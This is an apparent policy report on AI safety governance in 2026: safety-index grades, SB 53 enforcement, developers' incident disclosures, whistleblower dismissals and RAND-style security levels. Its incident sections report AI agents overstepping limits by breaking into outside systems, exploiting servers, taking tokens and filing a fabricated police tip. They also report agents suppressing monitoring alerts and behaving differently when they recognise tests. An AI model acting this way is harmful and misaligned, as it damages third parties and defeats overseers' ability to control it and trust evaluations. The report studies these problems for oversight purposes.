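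A transparency index measures what companies reveal, so a developer can score well by accurately describing poor safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to grade the practices themselves. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gathered evidence on 37 indicators, and a panel of outside experts graded nine companies in six domains. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

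| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | The other six companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ to F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | C- to F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- to F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ to F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ to D- |

All three leading companies got their best grade for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival. In the panel's judgement, they are better at telling the public about their risks than at controlling the most serious ones. The gap between domains is more informative than the grades, since another panel might mark everyone more generously. But an institute that worries about human extinction chose the panel, which may have made it harshest on existential safety.

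The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). OpenAI had shared the top grade of C+ in the previous edition, in December 2025, according to an article on Magzter. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral, the leading European company, came last, although the Future of Life Institute regards the European Union as a leader in regulating AI safety.

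Security is not one of the six domains, so the grades don't show which company's model weights would be easiest to steal. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades also don't certify that a particular model is safe to use.

### The first year of SB 53

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 made large developers' safety frameworks binding, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own. OpenAI had classed its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

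OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work on its own for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report that came with the model.

OpenAI may well have meant the rule the way it says it did. But it wrote the rule, decided how to read it, and published that reading alongside the model whose release depended on it. It is hard to show that a developer in this position has broken its own rule, especially since SB 53 excuses false statements about compliance that were reasonable and made in good faith. No court or regulator has publicly ruled on the allegation. Singer and colleagues think California's management of AI risks will be shaped for years by several choices, including how detailed a framework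 must be. This dispute supports them, because outsiders could have settled it by reading a more precise framework.

Promises about security have the same weakness, because SB 53 sets no standard for them. If outsiders cannot agree on what a published threshold for hacking ability means, they will find it even harder to enforce a vague promise about who can access a server they will never see.

When California sued OpenAI, it relied on older laws. In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced the subpoena and broader monitoring of the industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued on 16 November, but neither of the claims listed in IBTimes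 UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) is directly under SB 53.

The state is seeking small penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, although it could count differently. The state also wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from misconduct, which would matter much more to the company than the penalties.

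Even after the subpoena, Bonta's office did not know the full extent of the problem. The office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and will keep working with the office. No court has ruled on the claims.

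### Anthropic's incident reports

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own models' hacking tests for similar incidents and stopped all such tests. A week later, it disclosed that three models had gained access to outside organisations' systems, in incidents dating back to April. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

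Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out others that it should have included. Anthropic discovered the error in August, when it was collecting transcripts to share with the outside evaluator METR and found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported on 9 September that it had found nothing else as serious. No human team could read so many transcripts, but the method depends on one Claude model recognising misconduct by another.

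A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases, some involving websites run by federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic called the cases much less severe, so they do not contradict the September report, but they show how little a reader could infer from "nothing else as serious".

In most of the incidents, Claude could not finish a task and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes three of them. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the server, used it to run its own commands there, and finished the calculations. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or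 the model accidentally closed it. Mythos 5 took access tokens from a local government's property map and queried the server behind the map directly.

The case that drew most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Anthropic had told it to do example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. Claude filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

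| What the AI did | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Three Claude models got into outside systems | From April 2026 | From 23 July | 30 July |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 did the same | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 9 October |

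The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another 11 to publish it. Reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, so even the 48-hour limit that California's expert panel has proposed could have saved only about nine of those 83 days. Monitoring tests as they run, which OpenAI asked California to require in August, would address the delay in detection.

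OpenAI has faced similar complaints. In June, one of its agents got into an Australian government portal for health statistics, and the public learned of it in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company took "way too long to inform the Government", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Anthropic's October report is also deliberately incomplete. Anthropic withholds the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gives less detail about each case for the same reason. Those are good reasons, but readers then have to trust Anthropic's statement that the real-world impact was "minimal". They can check this for the Philadelphia case because the police published their own account, which confirms that a filter marked the tip as spam and that nobody investigated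 it. But the police also treated it as serious that an AI system had presented invented information as if it came from a witness.

### What the incident reports led to

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic examined its own records and found break-ins that it might otherwise have missed for much longer. It has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also dropped some public tests and rebuilt others so that they no longer reach real websites, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company built software that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets online, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In June, by contrast, OpenAI's staff received an alert and decided that the test could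 continue.

On the day of Anthropic's October report, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that an official at the Federal Trade Commission called prompt disclosure "not optional". The federal requirement goes further than SB 53, which does not require companies to tell the victims, but it is easier to abandon because the administration can drop it without a vote in Congress.

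Plaintiffs have cited some of the same disclosures in court. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's report from early October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The complaint also cites OpenAI's later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, have separately sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX for unfair competition. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites the false police tip, the Australian break-in and other incidents that came to light after the attack on Hugging Face.

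These lawsuits show that someone will act on what companies reveal, but like penalties for known thefts, they may discourage companies from looking for problems. OpenAI says Bonta has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. A developer that had never searched its transcripts would have had less to publish that a prosecutor could quote. The nonprofits reduced this unfairness a little by suing five companies. A legal duty to monitor would reduce it more, because companies could no longer protect themselves by not looking.

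OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 also followed its own incident. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the company might partly want to hinder competitors and impress regulators and investors. Monitoring could still be a good idea, but these possible motives are a reason for legislators to ask smaller developers what it would cost them.

All these responses concerned models that acted without human direction, and none concerned stolen weights. This is partly because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, whereas the people a stolen model might harm have nothing to notice until someone uses it against them. They therefore cannot put similar pressure on a developer.

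### Tests that a model can recognise

A complete and truthful report may still describe a misleading test. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model often realised when it was being tested (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Newer models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found signs that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised an evaluation in 41.1 percent of samples when the model reasoned at length, according to Forkast. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November 2026, reports more such signs. These findings may understate how often models recognise tests, because a model could do so without mentioning it in its reasoning.

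A model's ability to recognise tests could distort their results. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10 percent of the tasks it takes to be real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 41 percent of tests, testers will see it break the rules in about 5.9 percent of them. If it recognises 90 percent, they will see a rate of 1 percent. The second result looks much safer, although the model behaves just as badly in real use. Recognition does not distort the results if the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test. Testers therefore need to know how recognition changes behaviour as well as how often it occurs.

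This makes some of OpenAI's best results hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face attack, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted scope. OpenAI deserves credit for turning an accident into a test that others can learn from. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol attacked something outside the authorised target 48 percent of the time when it ran without the safeguards used in products, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be much better behaved, but it could also have scored zero because it had learned to recognise this kind of temptation.

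OpenAI has acknowledged limits to what its tests show. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later. The revision explains which alignment tests OpenAI built after training, and how a "honeypot" test, which tempts a model to misbehave, relates to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. The link to training matters because a model trained on similar temptations may pass the test without having learned to behave well elsewhere. OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Experts can use this caveat to judge how much the score shows, but a journalist who reads only the headline score will miss it.

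The opposite mistake, treating real systems as simulated, can be just as dangerous. In all four of the break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the systems Claude attacked were real. A model that will attack systems in an exercise can do real damage if the developer is wrong about which systems are part of the exercise. A published result from such a test would describe the model's hacking ability accurately but leave out the danger of the test itself.

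Developers also look for bad intentions by reading a model's written reasoning. This works only if the reasoning is readable and reflects what the model does. Forkast reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but that a monitor that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Tomek Korbak was one of the OpenAI researchers who publicly worried about the change, and the company dismissed him a few weeks later.

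### Who inside a company can speak

Outsiders can seldom tell from a safety report whether it is true. According to CBS News, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If he is right, the public could not have known that these assurances were false, but some employees could have. Disclosure therefore depends on staff being able to correct a false statement, or help an outside investigator do so, without losing their jobs.

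OpenAI dismissed three such employees around the start of October 2026: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. That investigation had corrected OpenAI's explanation of why the agents broke in. He says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes OpenAI really dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

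Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers' letter to the company's safety bodies says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang warned that remaining staff would now fear raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

OpenAI's research leaders give a different account in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). They say an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. They say the breach of trust went beyond what the letter describes, but do not say what it was, because the company generally keeps employment matters private. They deny that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and say OpenAI is finalising contracts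 to place outside assessors inside the company.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outside commentators believed the researchers, while people at OpenAI stayed silent. Those colleagues could be afraid to speak, or they could know something they are not allowed to reveal. Either way, employees who deal with outside evaluators have a new reason to be cautious, because they know that three colleagues lost their jobs but not exactly what OpenAI considered a breach.

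SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but it may not cover a case like Korbak's. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and update whistleblowers every month, and the burden of proof shifts to the employer once an employee alleges retaliation. Legislators removed contractors from these protections before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law protects reports to the attorney general or a federal authority, and METR is neither. Much of Korbak's work was also ordinary cooperation with an investigator rather than a report of wrongdoing.

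A developer needs rules about what its staff send outside the company. An engineer who shares training methods with a friend at a research group may expose them to spies, just as one who sells them may, and a security team cannot always tell a helpful disclosure from a leak at the time. But rules strict enough to stop every leak would also keep outside investigators from learning what they need. A company can reduce this conflict by agreeing in writing beforehand what named employees may share with a named evaluator. The security team can then block everything else, and those employees can speak freely within the agreement.

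## Security controls and the attackers they are meant to stop

A minimum standard for every developer would help only if security controls can stop a state attacker. Arnold's fifth premise is that they can, at an acceptable cost, but he offers little evidence on either point. Since 2024, researchers and security engineers have tried to work out which measures would stop which attackers. Their work suggests that a developer can keep out most thieves with known measures. Nobody has yet shown that a working laboratory can keep out the most capable states, and trying to do so would change how its staff work.

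### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most people in this debate use terms from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, including national-security officials and security staff from frontier AI companies. It lists 38 ways of stealing weights, sorts attackers into five classes by the resources they could put into a single operation, and defines a security level for each class.

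| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources for one operation | Some measures the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
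| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Fewer people with access, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, and the help of a state | Hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
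| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, and access built up over decades | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The resources given for each level are rough upper limits. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can mount SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve their largest efforts for a handful of targets. The level a developer needs therefore depends on how badly a foreign state wants its model. SL4 might protect a company that is one of a state's hundred targets, but not one of its few top priorities.

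The simplest controls limit who can reach the weights. At SL3, the company reduces the number of people with access and makes them work through software that lets them use the model but makes it hard to copy. Some of the experts said the number with access must fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

From SL4 upwards, the company can no longer trust software alone to protect the weights, so it needs hardware that enforces the most important rules. One example is a device that physically limits how much data can leave. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and the device lets out ten gigabytes a day. That is enough for more than a billion words of text a day, but even an undetected thief would need 200 days to send out the weights. The method works because a model is much larger than its answers. It is better suited to a model used by a few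 thousand researchers than to one used by hundreds of millions of customers, because answers to that many people add up to a lot of data. Some of the experts thought such limits extremely useful, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

Facilities, staff and suppliers need protection too. A company at SL3 searches its data centres for intruders and unauthorised devices. At SL4 it occasionally tests its employees' integrity, and at SL5 it buys hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources or makes its own. Spending more on one kind of protection does not make up for a gap in another. Perfect encryption achieves little if a spy can bribe the engineer who holds the keys, or if a second copy of the weights is on a less secure server.

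The levels are based on expert judgement rather than test results, so installing every measure on the SL4 list does not prove that a company can stop a state agency. RAND also warns that the lists are not a complete standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. The most skilled attacks seldom become public, so the known cases probably understate what states can do, which gives the pessimists some support. In 2024, RAND concluded that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national-security agencies.

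### Why know-how is harder to guard

Limiting outgoing data does not protect an idea that fits on one page. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework to the know-how for building models, drawing on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. They point out that a thief needs only one form of an insight, whether code, a document or someone's memory, and that a valuable insight can leak through a casual conversation at a party.

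The experts worried most about a company's own staff. Spies may bribe employees or get their own candidates hired, but staff also give away secrets by accident, for example in a conference talk. Some attack methods would work even for amateurs because they depend on the company's mistakes, such as exposed passwords.

The main defence is to divide the research into compartments so that few people know all of it. At the second of the report's five levels, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. At the third, the company formally defines the compartments and monitors what passes between them. The fourth adds encryption to separate the compartments, and at the fifth nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Staff at the fifth level could not do this research from home, would face travel restrictions, and might have to live on site. These rules would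 hamper AI research in particular, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

Whether the protection is worth this much depends on what a thief can do with the insight. Stolen weights give anyone with enough chips a working model at once. An insight improves every later model, but only for a thief with the chips, data and engineers to train one. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer using two-year-old methods would need about eight times as much computing power as one using current methods. For a country short of chips, stealing the newer methods could therefore be worth more than stealing any single model.

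Some insights stay valuable for years, while others lose their value within weeks because researchers elsewhere discover them independently or find something better. A company that restricted access to all of them equally would slow its own research to protect many ideas its rivals were about to have anyway. To be more selective, it has to guess which insights will last, and the people best able to guess are the researchers whose work the restrictions would slow.

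### A draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from March 2026, is the fullest plan for stopping the most capable state attackers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote it for a non-profit task force whose technical group has about 100 members, including engineers from frontier laboratories and government security specialists. The task force does not expect laboratories to adopt SL5 immediately, but wants them to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put it into effect within six months of deciding to do so.

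The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves many other necessary measures to later versions. Its 43 controls, in ten families, are written as additions to the US government's standard catalogue of security controls. The laboratory would develop and train its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, the weights would be kept in separate "enclaves", where only tested and digitally signed code could run. Two authorised people would have to be present in the rooms that house these systems, and nobody could bring in a wireless device.

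Three kinds of preparation have to start early. Shielded buildings take years to construct. Chip makers have to include security features before they finalise a design, so a laboratory that wants protected chips in 2029 has to negotiate with suppliers well before then. Current products have gaps, according to the draft. For example, some protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor, which an attacker might already control. The laboratory also needs a programme for vetting and monitoring staff, although Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough without the government.

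The draft acknowledges several unsolved problems. No existing method reliably detects training data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model. It is also unclear whether encryption can protect a long-distance link between two data centres against a state. If it cannot, staff would have to carry large transfers on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but leaves open whether such a certificate means much.

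Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory that is close to automating AI research and gains more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Their planned network supports research, training and use inside the company, but a developer could not keep a model on it and also offer that model to the public over the internet. SL5 may therefore be practical for a few internal models long before it is practical for the ones customers use.

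### How well laboratories are protected now

Estimates of the laboratories' current security come from a small group of people, few of whom can reveal their evidence. In *Security*, a talk in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) judged that most frontier laboratories had just finished SL2 and were moving to SL3, while a few had begun some SL4 work and others were much further behind. She called this her own estimate and noted that no public source gives the levels. She works with the companies' engineers and so is better informed than most outsiders, but her task force exists to improve security and might be inclined to emphasise the problem.

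A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the companies at roughly SL3, without explaining how it reached that figure. The essay points to lapses at Anthropic in early 2026. The company revealed the existence of Claude Mythos Preview too early through a misconfigured website system, let outsiders reach the model through a contractor, and accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. These mistakes suggest weak routines, but none of them exposed model weights, which a company may guard much more carefully than its website.

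Anthropic's own account is more favourable. In a February 2026 risk report, which *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites, the company said that it allows only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure. It said that it also limits outgoing data, but it does this through its network, whereas SL4 requires hardware limits. Anthropic knows its systems best, but it also has an interest in describing them favourably. Even if both statements are accurate, these two measures would not be enough to meet SL4, which includes dozens.

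Companies' promises are another kind of evidence. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for comparably dangerous models. Actual security may be better, since these promises are only minimums. OpenAI's framework does require extra security for its most dangerous class of models, even if they are never released, but the details are vague or missing.

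Gladstone AI's April 2025 report, on which Arnold relied, describes particular weaknesses, such as data centres' exposure to cheap attacks, but does not assign levels. Its investigators had access to the industry, so it is useful evidence that such weaknesses existed. But outsiders cannot repeat the investigation, and finding a weakness at one site does not show how common it is. The companies have also had more than a year and a half to fix what Gladstone found.

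None of this evidence suggests that any laboratory could reliably stop a state. In December 2026, the Financial Times also found that OpenAI and Anthropic were still vulnerable to the most skilled state hackers. The agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the people behind them know and advise one another. IFP's proposal, for instance, comes from people who worked on RAND's levels. An independent team that attacked each laboratory with its permission and reported the results in confidence would provide much better evidence.

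### What the controls cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the measures for protecting insights at the first two levels as ordinary good practice that hardly affects daily work. Staff start to notice the restrictions at the third level, and the top two would probably change how the whole organisation operates. The experts who wanted strong security and those who worried about its burden agreed that the burden was heavy and the threat was real.

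IFP estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. It proposes testing the design in small pilots, then having the government own the full-scale centres and run them with private partners. IFP gives no breakdown of the estimate, so it is only a rough guide to scale. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, so the largest companies could raise that much, but few others could.

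Lost research time may burden developers more than the expense of construction. The draft SL5 standard bars engineers from writing and running code interactively where the weights are, and requires a person to check suspicious outside data before anyone can use it. Thiergart warns that the strict compartments of government secrecy would reduce AI companies' productivity prohibitively, and that few of their engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. A company that adopts such controls alone also risks falling behind its competitors, which is one of two reasons IFP gives for expecting the market to produce too little security. A common requirement, whoever sets it, would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covers, but not against foreign rivals.

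Anthropic has provided an example of how safety work can delay development. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said that he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by then, and that no incident had prompted the decision to postpone.

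Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is using the delay to move more than 100 additional employees to work on security, monitoring, safeguards and alignment (making models behave as people intend). It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic insights. It is also replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were. Amodei said that AI was finding flaws on a similar scale across the industry.

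Amodei admitted that holding back models had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 percent on the day of the announcement, though a share price can move for many reasons, especially within two weeks of a company's going public. The delay is also an imperfect measure of how much security measures slow the company, because part of the time is for alignment. The delay happens once, whereas rules that slow every experiment would take up the company's time every year.

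### What the controls leave open

When a company sells access to a model, a competitor can train another model on its answers, which developers call distillation. The competitor gets an imitation rather than a copy, and still needs chips and a model of its own to train, but guards and encrypted servers do not prevent distillation. Only a company that stopped selling access could rule it out. RAND lists distillation among the ways of taking a model's abilities, and its SL3 measures include limiting how many requests one account can make. The draft SL5 standard suggests removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. Such measures make distillation slower and its results worse, but RAND's experts agreed that nobody knew how well many defences specific to AI would work.

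Security controls also lose their purpose once a developer publishes a model's weights, as RAND notes, because anyone can then download them. Thiergart observed in 2025 that Chinese developers seemed to be publishing the weights of most of their models. A criminal group or small state that cannot steal an American model can therefore wait for a comparable open one. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the best Chinese models are open, security delays the spread of a given ability by roughly that long. The delay is longer if Chinese developers keep their best models private, because open models then lag further behind American ones.

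A rival can also make the same discoveries independently. Controls on an American laboratory do not slow a Chinese laboratory's own research, and they may help the Chinese laboratory if they slow the American one.

Finally, a developer can misjudge its own model or its own tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026 besides the attack on Hugging Face. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability. Google disclosed the break-ins in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Meta's Muse broke into another company during a test run by Irregular, an AI security company, after a configuration mistake gave the model internet access. None of these cases involved a spy or a stolen model.

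Stronger isolation might well have prevented these break-ins, since a model cannot break into an outside company from a network with no outside connection. But the draft SL5 standard protects only models that exceed danger thresholds the laboratory sets, so a laboratory that underestimates a model will leave it on an ordinary network. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a partial remedy. Companies would keep a complete list of the models they use internally, check each one automatically for possible dangers, and by default apply stricter security to any that are riskier than their best public model. The riskier models would include versions without safeguards, which researchers use for testing and which would be especially useful to a thief.

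### How many months a theft could save a rival

If a rival would soon build an equally good model anyway, stealing one saves it only the time it would have needed. Let G be the number of months the rival would need to match a new American model without stealing it. If the theft happens t months after the model is finished, and the thief needs d months to get the copy working, the theft saves

G − t − d months,

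or nothing if the result is negative. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's estimate of the American lead. He used it to argue that a six-week delay is substantial, and the smaller the lead, the more substantial the delay looks. The table uses his range and assumes that the thief needs one month to get the model working.

| When the theft happens | Saved if G is 6 months | Saved if G is 9 months | Saved if G is 12 months |
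|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month after the model is finished | 4 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| 6 months after | Nothing | 2 months | 5 months |
| 10 months after | Nothing | Nothing | 1 month |

Under these assumptions, a developer should focus on protecting its newest models, because older ones quickly lose their value to a rival state. But for several reasons, a theft could save more time than the table suggests.

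A nine-month lead means that Chinese models today are about as good as American ones were nine months ago. Chinese developers will reach today's American level in nine months only if they improve as fast as the Americans did. According to WSOC-TV, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the Americans made those nine months of progress at twice the Chinese pace, Chinese developers would need 18 months, and a chip shortage could delay them further.

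The published gap may also be too small, because it probably compares publicly available models. A developer's best internal model may be months ahead of its products, and a spy would prefer to steal that one. A spy who stayed in place and copied each new model would do more harm than a single theft, because the rival could remain only one or two months behind indefinitely without catching up through its own work. If the spy also stole algorithmic insights, they would speed up the rival's own research even after the stolen models were out of date.

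The calculation also assumes that the thief is the closest competitor. A terrorist group or a state without its own laboratory might never build such a model, so without the theft it would have to wait until someone published a similar one. Even a few months can be enough to do great harm. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and proof that an attacker can exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to about 10 hours.

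Closing the gap would not remove the need for security either. Thiergart argues that two countries with equally good models would have a stronger reason to sabotage each other, especially if AI was doing most of the research and losing a few weeks might decide which country led. This is a forecast, but it shows why an estimate based only on theft cannot determine how much protection a laboratory needs.

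The same arithmetic can show whether controls protect more of a developer's lead than it loses through slower research. Suppose that stricter controls slow an American developer's research by 10 percent, or 1.2 months of progress a year, and cut the yearly chance of theft from 30 percent to 10 percent. If a theft would save the rival seven months, the controls preserve an average of 1.4 months of the lead each year, slightly more than the developer loses. If they slowed research by 15 percent, the developer would lose 1.8 months a year, more than the controls preserve. But if the rival needed 18 months to catch up on its own, an early theft would save it 16 months, and the controls would preserve 3.2 months a year. Even a 25 percent slowdown, or three months a year, would then be worth accepting to protect the lead, before counting any harm that a stolen model might do to other people.

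## How security requirements are set, checked and enforced

A security control that is worth its cost can still fail if a company installs it badly or stops paying for it. Arnold's fifth premise, that controls imposed by government would work at an acceptable cost, therefore depends partly on regulators. No country has regulated the security of frontier AI for long enough to test this premise, but the United States has for decades required private companies to protect reactors, dangerous chemicals, power grids, medical records and military secrets.

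*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report for RAND, compares these efforts. It describes seven "compliance regimes", meaning sets of security rules and the bodies that enforce them, although it lists eight cases. The study also included interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom worked at an AI laboratory at the time.

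There is little public data on how well the regulated companies' defences perform, so Mitch and colleagues could not say which regime produces the best security. Their study is more useful on how rules fail, because government auditors have documented many of the failures.

### Where security rules break down

Every regime in the study had four elements: a body with the capacity to run it, requirements, ways to verify compliance, and ways to enforce compliance. Where one of these was weak, more companies left gaps in their security.

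Standards for electricity companies were once voluntary. An industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Council, wrote them but could not enforce them, and some companies did not comply. Congress authorized penalties in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

A regulator with legal powers can still lack staff. The Department of Health and Human Services enforces security rules for medical records at more than a million organisations. Between 2010 and 2023, its number of investigators fell by 30 percent, to 60 at one point, while complaints and data breaches rose. FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, fell so far behind that some agencies used services it had not approved. A regulator of frontier AI would oversee far fewer companies, but would have to compete with them for people who understand the technology.

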